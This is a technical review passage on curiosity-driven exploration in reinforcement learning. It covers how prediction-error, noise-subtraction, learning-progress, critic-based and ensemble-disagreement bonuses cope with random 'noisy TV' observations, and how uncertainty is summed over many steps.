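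In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues changed RND so that the predictor had to forecast the random features of the next observation from the current observation and action, and kept the rest of the method the same. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The games sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one ("sticky actions"), so an agent near a doorway couldn't know whether one more step would take it through, and the prediction error there never went away. The agent's final average score was 400, against 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for an agent with no bonus. It behaved similarly in Private Eye, scoring 33 against 8,666 for RND. In Venture, the two bonuses gave similar scores (1,712 for next-state prediction and 1,859 for RND).

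The harm therefore depends on whether the agent can find a source of noise and keep returning to it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a doorway and an occasional repeated action were enough to provide one.

### Known images and new ones

Random network distillation (RND) does not keep giving a bonus for random transitions, because it does not predict which observation comes next. Suppose a television switches at random among ten equally likely images, and each image's features are ten numbers, with a 1 for that image and 0 for the others. The best forecast of the next image's features is 0.1 for each number, and its squared error stays at 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9 however long the agent watches. RND instead trains a network to match the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network for the image already on the screen. After enough views of all ten images, its error is close to zero, whatever order they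 appear in.

This no longer works if every image is new. A screen of 200 random black or white pixels can show 2^200 images, or about 10^60, so the agent will almost certainly never see the same one twice. The error stays high unless what the predictor learns from earlier images carries over to later ones. This failure differs somewhat from that of next-state prediction, because the predictor has not yet learned the target's output for the new image but could, although learning it would teach the agent nothing about the environment.

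Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders by adding an action that replaced the next frame with pictures from CIFAR-10, a large collection of small photographs. The action trapped both RND and the agent with features learned by predicting actions. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) likewise warns that if noise is diffuse enough, an agent may never learn the function it is trying to predict. Lidayan and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that a bonus for new-looking states can miss a place where familiar-looking states follow one another in a new way.

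### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep next-state prediction and try to remove the noise from the error. Their network makes two predictions for each pixel, a mean and a variance σ̂². For a pixel with squared error e², training minimises

e²/(2σ̂²) + (w/2) ln σ̂²

where w is a weight that the experimenter chooses. A large variance makes the error in the left-hand term count for less, while the logarithm stops the variance from growing without limit. The bonus is e² − uσ̂², averaged over the pixels, with u as a second weight.

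The best variance is the average error divided by w. With w = u = 1, the variance for the random pixel settles at 0.25 and the bonus falls to zero, as it should.

However, the same formula applies to all errors. Suppose a pixel is predictable, but the network has not learned it yet and its squared error stays at 0.25. The best variance is again 0.25, and if the network learns that variance before it learns the mean, the bonus disappears while there is still something to learn. The method therefore depends on the variance estimate adapting slowly, or being based on similar transitions where the network has already learned the mean. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to subtract only the aleatoric part, and that variance estimates may be unreliable on unfamiliar data. An exploring agent depends on these estimates most when the data is unfamiliar.

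Their settings also change the size of the bonus. In the grid mazes, w was 0.1, so the ideal variance for the random pixel is 2.5, ten times the true value. They also set negative bonuses to zero there. In the video games, w was 1 and u was 2, so a fully learned random pixel gets a bonus of −0.25. These choices give more protection against noise, but the bonus no longer estimates the epistemic part of the error.

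In the mazes, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. These values greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary prediction-error agent visited, but hardly affected the agent that subtracted noise. In the two video games, noise subtraction did best when the noisy action was available. Without that action, RND and learned features both did better, perhaps because the noise-subtracting agent predicted raw pixels.

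Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an unintended trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves and comes back. An agent with learned features kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks nor the explosions. Its score went up because banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. With noise subtraction, the agent covered more of the maze but scored poorly. Ranking the two bonuses by game score alone would therefore have favored the one that explored less.

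### Rewarding learning progress

A learner can also detect noise by checking whether training reduces its prediction error. Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) rewards the change over time in how reliable the agent expects its predictions to be. In a simple version, the agent measures its error on a transition, trains on that transition, measures the error again, and uses the difference as the bonus. The bonus should vanish for noise, because noise cannot be learned.

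Rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction error may still reward noise if the agent measures the reduction on the observation it has just trained on. Suppose each update moves the forecast for a pixel a tenth of the way towards the latest value. The squared error for that value then falls by 19%, since 0.9² = 0.81. For a pixel that is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, this drop averages about 0.05 per visit and never fades, although the forecast is no better for the next value. For a pixel that is always white and starts with a forecast of 0, the drop is 0.19 on the first visit but less than 0.05 from the eighth visit on. From then on, the agent gets a larger bonus, on average, from the random pixel than from the one it is still learning to predict.

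Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. The agent updates its model of the environment periodically. A second network, the error model, learns to predict how large the previous version's error was for a given observation and action. The bonus is

b = (predicted log error of the previous version) − (log error of the current version)

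Each version's error is measured on transitions it has not yet trained on, so memorising one outcome does not count as progress. Both versions predict the random pixel equally badly, so the bonus there averages zero.

Hou and colleagues prove that an idealised form of the bonus is at least IG/c, where c is a positive constant and IG is the information gain, the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about the model's weights after and before seeing the data. They also prove that, under a further condition, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes that the probability of the data depends on the weights only through the mean squared error. It also averages the earlier error over a whole prior, whereas the practical method uses the recent errors of one network.

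Hou and colleagues describe the bonus as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality does not establish that. It rules out a small bonus for a large gain but allows a large bonus for a small one, so the bonus could still rank two transitions in the wrong order.

The logarithm also affects the size of the bonus. If each update reduces the squared error on a predictable pixel by 19%, the bonus is ln(1/0.81), or about 0.21, whether the remaining error is 0.5 or 0.0005. The bonus measures the model's improvement relative to its error, not how much the agent has left to learn. If a transition took many examples before the forecasts improved, it would receive no bonus until then, even though the agent was completely ignorant of it.

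The first experiment involved no exploration. The model learned that an image of a handwritten 0 is followed by the same image, while a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the bonuses for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. With noise subtraction, they took about 400 steps and differed in the meantime.

In a 3D maze with 2,176 states, Learning Progress Monitoring visited more states than any other method when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when the idle action produced a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states in the episode visited the most, with 1,276. The reported averages imply that Learning Progress Monitoring visited almost as many, about 1,269.

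A second exploration test used MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and returned a random observation. For five of the seven methods, the table gives the percentage of the state space covered, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
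| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Error in features learned by predicting actions | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage to noise, but four of the other six methods covered more than it did in the version without noise. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version could be chance, since its results varied by about 15 points between runs. Noise subtraction lost 60% of its coverage here, although noise had hardly affected it in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' mazes.

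Hou and colleagues also ran Atari games in two versions, the original and one with a noisy idle action. Learning Progress Monitoring did best in four of the six comparisons they report. In Space Invaders, adding the noise lowered its score by 3.9%, while the score of the method that did best without noise fell to zero.

The method needs an error model that can estimate the previous version's error well at the current observation and action. If the estimate is too high, the agent earns a bonus for progress it has not made, and if it is too low, real progress goes unrewarded. The estimate is least certain for transitions the agent has rarely or never tried, because the error model has little data on them.

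### Comparing with the final error

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts from a different objective, which is for each update to reduce the model's error on every transition the agent has seen, not only the latest one. Measuring that reduction directly would mean testing the model on the agent's whole history at every step.

Fortunately, most of the terms cancel. Suppose the error on one transition is 1.0 when the agent meets it, and then 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 after successive updates. The improvements are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and they add up to 0.8, which is the initial error minus the final one. Without discounting, the total improvement over the whole of training is therefore the sum, over all visits, of

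(error at the time of the visit) − (error at the end of training)

The agent's final error is unknown in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. The bonus is the current error minus the critic's estimate. Setting the estimate to zero gives the ordinary prediction-error bonus, and replacing it with the error after one update gives the one-step progress bonus. If the model ends up as good as possible, its final error is pure noise. A limited model's final error also includes whatever that model cannot learn, so the linear model with the two switches would eventually earn no bonus for its pixel.

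The experiment testing this idea uses a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The model has to predict the pattern from the cell's position. The agent starts just on the noisy side of the border and moves one cell at a time for 35,000 steps. It makes 30% of its moves at random and otherwise chooses the neighbouring cell with the highest recent bonus.

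The table gives the final error on the predictable cells, averaged over five runs, and the share of the last 5,000 steps the agent spent in those cells. The error is the square root of the summed squared errors over the 200 pixels, so a forecast of 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07.

| Bonus | Final error | Time in predictable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
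| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic, lookup table as critic | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Curiosity-Critic, network as critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, true noise level given | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The prediction-error agent's forecasts for the predictable cells were no better than predicting 0.5 for every cell. RND explored both halves when its input was the position, which repeats, but stayed in the noisy half when its input was the pixels, which were always new there.

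One-step progress did worse than random moves on average, and in four of the five runs. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the scatter in an estimate based on a single observation. Judging by the random pixel, a second cause may be that training on an observation always reduces the error on that same observation. Bhaskara and Wang also stress that random movement is unusually effective here, because the grid has no obstacles and the predictable half begins next to the starting cell. The result is good evidence that a progress bonus can do harm, but not that random exploration is generally better.

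Their explanation for visit counts is less convincing. They argue that the count-based agent learned little because it kept spending time on noisy cells. But it spent more of the final steps in the predictable half than the random agent did, and its error was still more than twice the random agent's. The agent with a lookup-table critic spent only 32% of those steps there and had one of the lowest errors. Time in the predictable half therefore does not fully explain the results. The order in which an agent visits cells may also matter, since the model trained on only one observation at a time.

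The critic cannot observe the final error, so it trains on the error just after each update, which is also what the one-step progress bonus subtracts. For the random pixel, with the same updates as before, even a critic that learns the average of this error perfectly leaves an average bonus of 0.05. Unlike one-step progress, the critic averages over many visits, and the network version also shares what it learns between cells in the same row or column. Both seem to help. The lookup table, which only averages, ended well ahead of one-step progress, and the network brought the error below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 25,300 for the table.

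Setting negative bonuses to zero, as Bhaskara and Wang do, adds another small reward for noise. If the difference between the error and the critic's estimate is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the average bonus rises from zero to about 0.04.

The critic's overestimates can be harder to correct than its underestimates. If the critic puts the final error of a noisy cell too low, the agent keeps coming back, and Bhaskara and Wang point out that each visit gives the critic another example to learn from. But if it puts the final error of a learnable cell too high, the bonus there is zero and doesn't draw the agent back, so the mistake may persist. This could happen early in training. During about the first 500 steps, the critic's estimates for the predictable cells rose because the model's errors there were still large and the critic could not yet predict that they would fall.

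In the noisy half, the critic's estimate was within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. That is fast, but every noisy cell had the same amount of noise, which made it easy to generalise from one cell to another. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on images or in larger environments. They also compared only bonuses that need a single model of the environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic distinguishes noise from ignorance better than an ensemble would.

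## Is disagreement between models a better measure?

Curiosity-Critic has to estimate how much of a model's error will remain at the end of training. An agent with an ensemble avoids this by training several models on its data and using the variance of their predictions as the bonus. Calculating the bonus doesn't require comparing the predictions with what happened.

In the earlier example, a pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random, with equal probability. After n observations, the agent bootstraps its data, giving each model its own sample of n observations drawn with replacement. Each model predicts the average of its sample, and the predictions differ by chance with a variance of about 0.25/n. After 100 observations, this variance is about 0.0025, while the squared error for the next pixel is still about 0.25. If half the observations were white, the exact posterior variance under a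 uniform prior is 0.0024, so the disagreement in this example is also about the right size.

None of the models can predict the next pixel, but their predictions agree. Minimizing squared error leads each model to predict the average, and large resamples of the same data have nearly the same average.

### Disagreement as expected information gain

The agent can calculate the information gain from an observation only after seeing the next state, which is too late for choosing the action. As Caron and colleagues show, the agent can calculate its expected value in advance as

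H(average forecast) − average of H(each forecast)

where H is entropy, each forecast is one possible world's probability distribution over next states, and the averages are over the posterior. With the models of an ensemble in place of the posterior, this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far several distributions differ.

Suppose two models both give a pixel a 50% chance of being white. The expected gain is ln 2 − ln 2 = 0. For another pixel, one model gives a 90% chance and the other 10%. The average is again 50%, but each forecast has an entropy of only 0.325, so the expected gain is 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37. A bonus based on the entropy of the average forecast would be the same for both pixels.

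Expected information gain and the variance of the predictions are not interchangeable, however. If forecasts are Gaussian, with noise variance s² and a variance of v among their means, the expected gain is

½ ln(1 + v/s²)

If the variance v of the agent's belief about the mean is 0.01, the expected gain from the next visit is 0.35 when the noise variance s² is also 0.01, but only 0.005 when s² is 1. The agent is equally uncertain about the mean in both cases, but it would learn little from one very noisy observation. The expected gain measures how much the next visit should reduce the remaining uncertainty, v.

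### When the bonus fades to zero

Caron and colleagues prove that information gain goes to zero as data accumulate, because the posterior concentrates on the true model. They assume that the next state is a fixed function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise of constant variance, that the prior gives some probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one, and that enough data can distinguish the true model from the alternatives.

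One step of the proof is not rigorous for continuous unknowns. It subtracts the entropy of a fully concentrated posterior from itself to get zero, but that entropy is minus infinity, so the difference is undefined. The Gaussian formula gives the result directly, because v goes to zero while s² does not.

How fast the bonus shrinks depends on the problem. For a suitable Gaussian process prior, Caron and colleagues show that the posterior concentrates at a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of inputs and α measures how smooth the true function is. If the bonus fell at this rate with α = 2, halving it would take 8 times as much data for two inputs and 64 times as much for eight. The bonus can fall faster than the posterior concentrates. For a single unknown mean, with equal prior and noise variances, v/s² is 1/(n + 1) after n observations, so the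 expected gain is about 1/(2n).

That is also faster than 1/√n, which Kolter and Ng found to be the fastest a bonus can shrink and still have a worst-case guarantee. The standard deviation of the predictions, √v, falls as 1/√n, so an agent that needs its bonus to cover its likely errors should use the standard deviation. The variance and the information gain would still rank these states in the same order.

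Caron and colleagues tested this fading in two versions of MountainCar, one with uniform noise and one with more noise at high speed and near the valley floor. An agent acting at random collected the data, and the team recorded each signal every 64 steps. Expected information gain, computed from an ensemble, fell towards zero along similar curves in both versions. Prediction error and forecast entropy both levelled off well above zero, and the entropy stayed higher in the version with uneven noise.

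The theorem is about an exact posterior, though, and an ensemble is only a substitute for one. Disagreement between its models can also be zero because they are too similar.

### Models that start alike

If all the models start with the same weights and train on the same data in the same order, they remain identical. Their disagreement is then zero even in places the agent has never visited.

Different random starting weights prevent this, but they also determine how much the models disagree. In the linear example used for random network distillation (RND), training on the input (1, 0) never changed the second weight. If an ensemble is trained this way, its disagreement at (0, 1) equals the variance of that weight's starting values. Small starting weights therefore give the agent a small bonus for (0, 1), even though it knows nothing about that input.

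Bootstrapping adds variation only where the data vary. If a pixel was white in all 100 observations, every resample contains 100 white pixels, and every model forecasts 1. Every model also forecasts 1 after a single white observation, even though the posterior standard deviation under a uniform prior is still 0.24. Osband and colleagues point out that if an agent has never received a reward, its bootstrapped ensemble may learn to predict zero for every state. The models then agree everywhere, although this is when the agent most needs a reason to explore.

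### Adding a random function to each model

The solution that Osband and colleagues propose is a prior function. Each model k predicts

f_k(x) + p_k(x)

where f_k is a trainable network and p_k is a random network that never changes. Training fits the sum to the data, so f_k learns to compensate for p_k at the inputs the agent has seen. Elsewhere, f_k has no reason to cancel p_k, and the sums can stay far apart.

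In linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this method gives exact samples from the posterior. It draws the weights of p_k from the Bayesian prior, adds fresh noise to every label, and penalises large weights in f_k by the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance.

The simplest case shows why it needs both kinds of randomness. Let the unknown be one number, with prior and noise variances of 1. Model k has a random prior value p, and its n noisy labels are y₁ to yₙ. Minimising the sum of (yᵢ − p − f)² plus f² gives a prediction of

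p + f = (p + Σ yᵢ)/(n + 1)

Across models, p contributes a variance of 1 to the numerator and the added label noise contributes n. The variance of the prediction is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 1)², or 1/(n + 1), which equals the posterior variance. The table shows the effect of leaving out one source of randomness.

| Observations | Both (exact posterior) | Label noise only | Random prior only |
|---|---|---|---|
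| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.0001 |

The models agree completely before they have seen any data if they lack random priors. With random priors but no label noise, their disagreement is right at first but vanishes much too quickly.

For neural networks the result is no longer exact, and Osband and colleagues use bootstrapping in place of added Gaussian noise. They also tested pulling each network's weights towards its own random starting weights, which is equivalent to adding a prior function in the linear case. In the DeepSea grid, with 20 networks in each ensemble, this penalty brought little or no benefit, and only the ensemble with added prior functions could solve large grids. Osband and colleagues suggest that the penalty has little effect on the output of a large network, whereas a prior function changes the output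 directly.

Epistemic neural networks generalize this idea. The network receives an input x and a random index z, and each z gives a different plausible function. An ensemble is the special case in which z selects one of several separate networks. Keeping z fixed across several inputs gives a joint prediction. In the room where either all ten boxes hold a coin or none do, half the values of z should predict ten coins and the other half none.

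### False confidence between clusters

A prior function helps only if it varies in the right places. Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared methods on a random function observed in three tight clusters. Both the bootstrapped ensemble and an ensemble with ordinary random networks as priors made confident but inaccurate predictions in the gaps between clusters.

They traced the second failure to the shape of the priors, which were almost straight lines over the range of inputs. Suppose the agent has data at x = 0 and x = 10, and each prior is exactly a straight line. If the trainable part learns the opposite line, it cancels the prior at both points and everywhere between them. The disagreement at x = 5 is then zero, although the nearest data is five units away.

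Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead build each prior from m random waves:

g(x) = √(2/m) Σ cos(ωᵢx + bᵢ)

With one input, each frequency ωᵢ comes from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/ℓ, and each shift bᵢ is uniform between 0 and 2π. With many waves, g behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process with length scale ℓ. If ℓ = 1, the prior's values at 0 and 5 have a correlation of about 0.000004, so fitting the data at 0 and 10 gives almost no information about the prior's value at 5. On the synthetic task, these Fourier priors kept the uncertainty high between the clusters.

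### Eight datasets with the middle removed

The same team also compared these ensembles on the eight regression datasets with the middle third held out, whose targets include concrete strength, wine quality and power plant output. They split each dataset ten times and set aside a tenth of the remaining data as familiar test points. Every ensemble had ten members.

The table gives mean results on these datasets and the results on the synthetic task. The correlation is between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error.

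| Ensemble | AUROC, eight datasets | Correlation, eight datasets | AUROC, synthetic | Correlation, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped, no priors | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.931 | 0.410 |
| Ordinary network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.995 | 0.393 |
| Fourier priors, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.997 | 0.681 |
| Fourier priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.997 | 0.596 |

On the real datasets, the method that best detected unfamiliar inputs had the lowest correlation with error, by a small margin. On the power-plant data, Fourier priors with ℓ = 0.25 raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.557 to 0.907, but the correlation with error was close to zero with and without them.

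This is partly because the scores used different test points. For the AUROC, Diaz-Bone and colleagues counted an unfamiliar input only if its error was larger than 90% of the errors on familiar inputs. The correlation included every test point. Suppose there are ten familiar inputs with no error and ten unfamiliar ones, only one of which has an error, of 1. A method that assigns an uncertainty of 1 to every unfamiliar input and 0 to every familiar one gets a perfect AUROC, but its correlation with the error is only 0.23. The high uncertainty on the other nine unfamiliar inputs is still correct, because the agent has no data on them and its predictions just happen to be good.

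The methods also used different information. To isolate the effect of the priors, Diaz-Bone and colleagues did not use the labels to train the networks that cancel the priors, and a separate network learned to predict the labels. The uncertainty from these ensembles would therefore be the same whether the function in the gap were flat or steep. The bootstrapped models learned from the labels, so their predictions could disagree more where the function was hard to predict.

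A short length scale probably made this worse. The inputs ran from 0 to 1, and in an exact Gaussian process with ℓ = 0.25, one noise-free observation reduces the standard deviation at a distance of 0.5 by only about 1%. Most inputs beyond that distance get nearly the same uncertainty, however much their errors differ. The uncertainty estimates can therefore separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones sharply, but they are little help in ranking the unfamiliar ones.

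Bootstrapping had a higher mean correlation than Fourier priors with ℓ = 0.25, but about four-fifths of the difference came from two of the eight datasets, on energy use and on yachts. Its correlation was higher on five of the eight. Fourier priors were better on both measures on the synthetic task, where the true function came from a Gaussian process with the same kind of kernel.

For exploration, these results favour Fourier priors as a signal of where data are missing, but they give less reason to trust the size of the bonus. Without labels or added label noise, such an ensemble's disagreement at a visited input goes to zero however noisy the outcome there is, a limitation it shares with a fully trained RND. The method also requires choosing ℓ. In their exploration experiments, Diaz-Bone and colleagues selected it separately for each environment by how well the agent explored, and the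 chosen values ranged from 1 to 7.5.

### Checking against a simulator

Regression datasets do not include an agent that chooses its own inputs. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested ensembles of models that predict how simulated robots move. Here the uncertainty is a penalty that keeps a policy trained inside the model away from states where the model is wrong. The simulator supplies the true next state, so they could measure the model's error exactly.

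In one test, they trained the models on data from one policy and measured errors on data from others. In the other, they trained policies inside the model with no penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed each predicted state and action in the simulator. These policies had learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

Each model predicts a mean and a noise variance, so there are several ways to measure the ensemble's uncertainty. The table gives the rank correlation between each of four such measures and the squared error, for a running robot (HalfCheetah) and a hopping one (Hopper).

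| Measure | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation from noise and disagreement together | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| KL divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

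The difference between the models' mean predictions, which measures only disagreement, ranks errors well on data from other policies. On HalfCheetah, it does much worse once a policy has learned to exploit the model's weaknesses. An exploring agent also selects its own data, but it goes where the models disagree rather than where they wrongly predict a high return.

The KL divergence shows that a measure can look better in theory but be unreliable in practice. For two Gaussians with equal variance s² and means a distance D apart, it is D²/(2s²). If the means differ by 0.01, the divergence is 0.5 for s = 0.01 and 50 for s = 0.001, so a small error in the predicted noise can affect it more than the difference between the means does. Lu and colleagues suggest that this measure suits smaller datasets than theirs. Expected information gain also compares whole distributions, so it too depends on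 the predicted noise, but with M equally weighted models it cannot exceed ln M.

Rank correlations compare the order of values but not their size. The ordinary correlations for the difference between means were lower, from 0.52 to 0.62. That measure also grows with the number of models in the ensemble. If the predictions are draws from a Gaussian, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 2.3 standard deviations for five models and 3.1 for ten, so going from five to ten raises the bonus by about a third even though the agent knows no more. The standard deviation was much more stable. Even so, when Lu and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight for Hopper, the best value with this measure was about 4.5 for one dataset and 37 for another.

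Lu and colleagues also tested how well each measure detected the 10% of predictions with the largest errors and the 10% of inputs farthest from the training data. The difference between means had an AUROC of 0.90 for errors and 0.77 for distance. This fits the regression results, where the ensemble without priors was the weakest detector of unfamiliar inputs but had the highest correlation with error. A model can be accurate far from its data if what it has learned carries over, and an agent then has less reason to explore there. But Lu and colleagues also mention a more troubling cause of the gap, which is that networks can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal features.

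### Models too small for the task

In Lu and colleagues' table, the noise that the models predicted tracked their errors almost as well as disagreement did. This should be puzzling, because the simulated robots have no randomness. *MOPO* (2020) similarly found that penalties based on predicted noise worked about as well as those based on disagreement on standard robot datasets, and better on tasks that took the agent outside its data.

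Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*. When a model is too simple for the environment, the part of the pattern it cannot represent looks like noise. They call this model inadequacy, and a network trained to predict its own noise can learn where it occurs.

An ensemble does not detect an error that all its models share. In the earlier example of the pixel controlled by two switches, every linear model trained on all four settings makes the same wrong prediction of 0.5, so the disagreement is zero.

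Abbas and colleagues showed the same effect with neural networks trained on 5,000 points of the curve

y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x

for x between −1 and 2. Networks with three hidden layers of 64 units fitted the curve, and their disagreement was large only outside that range. Networks with one layer of 64 units could not fit it, but they agreed on their wrong predictions within the range. Adding prior functions and bootstrapping did not help. The predicted noise did show where the errors were.

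They then trained 20 networks, with only four hidden units each, to predict the motion of Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing itself upwards. As training went on, disagreement became a worse guide to the squared error, while predicted noise became a better one. The two combined correlated most strongly with the error throughout. An agent that used disagreement to decide how far to trust the model's predictions did well early on, but its performance later collapsed.

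This is a serious fault for planning, because a planner needs to know where the model is wrong for any reason. But more visits would not fix these errors, so an exploration bonus that included them would hold the agent in place, as a noisy television does. Abbas and colleagues also measured the correlations on transitions from the agent's own stored experience, where a good exploration bonus should often be small. The combined measure that came out ahead in both studies is therefore better for planning but not for exploration.

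Limited capacity can still mislead an exploring agent in places it has not been. Suppose the agent has seen three settings of the two switches: both off, which gives a black pixel (0), and each switch on alone, which gives a white one (1). Linear models with an intercept fit these three observations perfectly, and all of them then predict 2 when both switches are on. The true value is 0. The models agree completely about a setting the agent has never tried, and linear prior functions would not change that. An exact Bayesian who considered only linear models would become just as confident after enough visits to the other three settings, because the true rule lies outside the prior. The theorem of Caron and colleagues excludes such cases. An agent that explored by plain visit counts would still try turning both switches on.

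## Does uncertainty survive being added up over many steps?

An agent chooses actions by their long-run value, so it needs an estimate of its uncertainty over a whole sequence of steps. Visit counts, RND errors and disagreement about the next state each describe a single step. Agents usually extend them by adding the bonus to the reward, so that the value function sums it over future steps. Whether this sum correctly measures long-run uncertainty depends on which quantity the agent adds at each step.

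### Adding variances

Suppose a path has 100 steps, and the agent's estimate of the reward at each step has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the total variance is 100 × 0.01 = 1 and the standard deviation for the whole path is 1. Adding the standard deviations instead gives 10, which is too large because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

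A count-based bonus of β/√n has the scale of a standard deviation, so an agent that adds it to the reward at every step sums standard deviations when it should sum variances. The agent should instead pass variances back through time and take the square root only when it compares actions. Because discounting multiplies a reward by γ, it multiplies the reward's variance by γ². On an infinite path with γ = 0.99 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step, the correct total standard deviation is about 0.71, while the discounted standard deviations add up to 10.

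A smaller weight λ can correct the summed bonuses only if they are too large by the same factor for every action. O'Donoghue and colleagues give an example in which the factor differs. One action ends the episode with a single reward of variance σ². Another leads through a chain of H states, each with its own independent reward of variance σ²/H. After n tries of each action, the standard deviation of either action's value is σ/√n. The summed bonus is σ/√n for the single reward but √H times as large for the chain, so the agent has to try the chain H times as often for the two bonuses to be equal.

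In a simulation with H = 10, the single reward averaged 1 and the chain averaged 0. An agent that summed bonuses took much longer to settle on the single reward than one that summed variances. Only the agent that summed variances used Thompson sampling to choose actions, so summing bonuses instead of variances may not explain the whole difference.

Adding variances is accurate only if the errors at different steps are independent. If all 100 steps give the same unknown reward, estimated with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same error repeats at every step. The standard deviation of the total is then 10, but adding variances gives 1. Adding standard deviations never underestimates the total uncertainty, however the errors are related, so it is the safer rule for an optimistic agent.

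### The uncertainty Bellman equation

The ordinary Bellman equation expresses the value of an action as its average reward plus the average value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = μ(s, a) + Σ π(a′ | s′) P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, a′)

Here μ is the average reward, P gives the probability of each next state, π gives the policy's probability of each next action, and the sum runs over next states and actions. Solving the equation with μ and P drawn from the agent's posterior gives one plausible set of Q values. The variance of Q over many draws is the agent's epistemic uncertainty about this policy's value.

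O'Donoghue and colleagues derive a similar equation for that variance. They assume that the agent never returns to a state within an episode and that no value exceeds Q_max in size. If the agent's knowledge of each state is also independent of its knowledge of later states, the variance of Q(s, a) is the variance of μ(s, a) plus the variance of the sum.

Let p̄ be the posterior average of P. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the variance of the sum is at most

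Σ π p̄ × Var(P Q′)/p̄²

where Q′ is the next value. Because P and Q′ are independent,

Var(P Q′) = Var(P) E[Q′²] + p̄² Var(Q′)

Replacing E[Q′²] with its largest possible value, Q_max², leads to the uncertainty Bellman equation:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σ π(a′ | s′) p̄(s′ | s, a) u(s′, a′)

ν(s, a) = Var(μ) + Q_max² Σ Var(P)/p̄

The local uncertainty ν acts as a reward, and u acts as its value function. After the last step of an episode, both u and the true variance are zero. At each earlier step, the two inequalities can only make u larger than the variance, so u is an upper bound throughout. With discounting, the term for the next step is multiplied by γ².

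The bound is exact for the chain of rewards, where the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain, but it can be loose when transitions are uncertain. In the earlier example, a door opens at random onto one of two rooms with the same exit. Suppose both rooms are known to be worth 1, the largest possible value. If the agent starts with a uniform prior over the odds and has seen each room about equally often in 97 visits, the variance of each transition probability is about 0.0025, and ν is about 0.01. The equation then gives the door's value a standard deviation of 0.1, although the door is worth exactly 1 whatever the odds are.

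The equation can also underestimate the true variance if its assumptions fail. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that a task with a fixed number of steps can avoid repeated states by treating each state as a separate copy at every time step. But the copies share unknown rewards and transitions, so their errors are not independent unless the agent learns about each copy separately. Suppose an agent collects the same unknown reward 100 times, and its estimate of that reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. The equation gives a standard deviation of 1 for the total, but the correct value is 10.

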